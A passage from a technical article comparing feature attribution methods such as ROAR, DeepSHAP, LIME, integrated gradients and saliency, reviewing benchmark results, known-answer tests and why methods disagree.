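3. Train a new model on the altered data.
4. Compare its accuracy with that of a model trained after removing random features.

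The new model was trained on altered data, so the replaced values are no longer unfamiliar to it. If the attribution identified the important features, removing them should reduce accuracy more than removing random features does.

But the test measures a different model from the one that produced the scores. Suppose x1 and x2 are always equal, the label is three times their value, and the original model is 2·x1 + x2. If the researcher removes x1, a new model can learn 3·x2 and lose no accuracy. The test then makes x1 look unimportant, although the original model relied on it more than on x2. Gevaert and colleagues excluded ROAR from their benchmark for this reason. They add that the shape of a removed area can give the new model information about what was in the picture.

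### Benchmark results

Gevaert and colleagues ran up to 14 measures on 256 correctly classified images from each of their eight datasets. They conclude that methods with desirable theoretical properties don't necessarily outperform methods that need less computation. Their main evidence is a comparison of DeepLIFT with DeepSHAP, which builds on DeepLIFT, draws on the theory of Shapley values and needs more computation. On most measures, DeepSHAP scored better on 60 to 80% of the ImageNet images. The gap was much smaller on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and on handwritten digits DeepLIFT scored better on most images by almost every measure.

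This comparison doesn't isolate completeness, since both methods aim to satisfy it. Their more relevant finding is that LIME and KernelSHAP performed very similarly on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although only KernelSHAP is complete. Both score whole regions of an image, and on some measures they beat several methods that score single pixels, but they did worse on others. The size of the scored regions may therefore have mattered more than completeness.

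Most of the measures had low correlations with one another, and many ranked the methods differently from image to image. Gevaert and colleagues recommend that users test several methods on their own data and model before choosing one.

#### Tests with a known answer

If researchers control what a model learns, they can check attribution scores against a known answer. Sarpong and Commey report that Bastings and colleagues do this for text classifiers by adding words to the training texts that give away the label. Bastings and colleagues confirm that the trained model uses these words, then check whether an attribution method ranks them near the top. This tests faithfulness better than asking people which words matter, because a model may rely on words that no person would choose.

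Katakam (2026), in *AGOP-IxG*, used artificial tables instead. Each had 5,000 rows and 20 features, of which only five or six affected the label. Katakam trained a network on each table and measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and the correct ones, ignoring their signs. The results are averages over four repeats with new data and new networks:

| Method | Linear rule | Nonlinear rule | Rule with interactions |
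|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| IG | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Gradient times input | 0.52 | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| LIME | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

LIME beat IG on the linear rule but lost to it on the other two, so which of them did better depended on the form of the model. IG and gradient times input scored almost the same on the two harder rules, although gradient times input generally doesn't satisfy completeness. Katakam's own method, which filters the gradient using patterns from the training data, had the highest correlation on all three rules, at 0.71, 0.52 and 0.53. This result is weaker evidence than an independent comparison would be, because Katakam invented the method.

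The "correct" scores also favour some methods over others. For the nonlinear rules, Katakam multiplied each feature's value by the slope of the true formula at the input. For x1² + x2 at (1, 1), this gives x1 twice the score of x2. But each term contributes 1 to the output, so IG with a baseline of zeros scores them equally and would lose marks even if the network had learned the formula perfectly.

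The networks had not learned the formulas perfectly either. On the two harder tables, they fitted every training label, including those that Katakam's added noise had changed. They may have used irrelevant features to memorise these labels. If so, a faithful method should give those features some credit.

Katakam also ran ROAR on two real datasets, one about incomes and the other about credit card defaults, and removed between 5% and 50% of the features. The score is the area under the accuracy curve, so lower is better:

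| Method | Income | Credit card default |
|---|---|---|
| IG | 0.3940 | 0.3813 |
| Gradient times input | 0.3942 | 0.3834 |
| LIME | 0.3951 | 0.3743 |
| SHAP | 0.3974 | 0.3755 |
| Katakam's method | 0.4005 | 0.3787 |

Katakam puts the spread at about 1.7%, which is right for the income data, but it is about 2.4% on the credit data. IG came first and LIME third on one dataset, while LIME came first and IG fourth on the other. Katakam concludes that all five methods find comparably important features, but the published scores include no random ranking, so we can't tell whether the methods all did well or all did badly. ROAR also needs one ranking for the whole dataset, and averaging the scores over all rows can hide errors in individual explanations.

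#### Eleven methods on images

A 2026 comparison, *A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods*, covers 11 methods, including saliency and IG but not LIME or feature permutation. It uses 5,000 ImageNet photographs and ten collections of medical images. On ImageNet, IG beat saliency on every measure for all three networks tested. These are the insertion and deletion results:

| Network | Insertion, saliency | Insertion, IG | Deletion, saliency | Deletion, IG |
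|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.187 | 0.320 | 0.086 | 0.055 |
| ViT-Base | 0.257 | 0.404 | 0.163 | 0.143 |
| CLIP | 0.173 | 0.298 | 0.093 | 0.068 |

Higher scores are better for insertion and lower scores are better for deletion. These scores are the clearest evidence in IG's favour, but completeness may not explain them. Grad-CAM, which highlights whole regions and isn't complete for pixels, had a better average rank than IG on all three networks.

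The medical results are less clear. With ResNet-50, saliency had a better average rank than IG on six of the ten collections, IG had a better one on three, and they tied on one. But two of the six measures, PIC and AIC, have identical values throughout these results, so the average ranks count the same result twice. If we count it once and compare the two methods measure by measure, IG wins more measures than saliency on seven of the ten collections. IG usually did better on insertion and deletion, while saliency's scores usually changed less when the image changed slightly.

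Guided backpropagation had the best average rank for ResNet-50 on ImageNet, at 3.83, but it fails the weight randomisation test. A high benchmark rank therefore doesn't guarantee that a method's scores depend on what the network has learned, and users need to run both kinds of test.

### Disagreement between methods

Satyapriya Krishna and colleagues measured how often attribution methods disagree. According to Sarpong and Commey, the study compared six methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction. Krishna and colleagues called this the disagreement problem, since a user who gets two different explanations has no obvious way to choose between them.

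When two methods disagree, both explanations are often correct. In the rent model, saliency and IG with a baseline of zeros rank the two features in opposite orders. A landlord who wants to know what makes up the rent can use IG's ranking, and one who wants to compare the effects of one-unit changes can use saliency's.

Sarpong and Commey propose that disagreement reveals something about the model only to the extent that the methods share their baseline, path, altered inputs and way of treating a feature as absent. Otherwise, it reflects the different choices behind the methods. This is a useful warning against treating every disagreement as an error, but the claim is too strong, because methods that make different choices can also reveal something about the model when they disagree. For the saturated network at x = 2, saliency gives 0 and IG gives 1. Together, these scores show that the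 output rose between the baseline and the input and had levelled off by x = 2. Gradient times input and IG with a baseline of zeros always agree on a linear model without a constant, so a difference between them shows that the slopes change along the path.

Disagreement points to an error when two calculations are meant to give the same number. If IG gives different scores with 50 and 300 steps, at least one calculation is inaccurate. If LIME gives different scores with two seeds, it needs more perturbed copies of the input, or better-chosen ones. A user comparing two methods can therefore start by repeating each one with more steps or copies. If the scores stop changing but the methods still disagree, the user can then compare their baselines, the size of the changes they make to the input, and the units of their scores.
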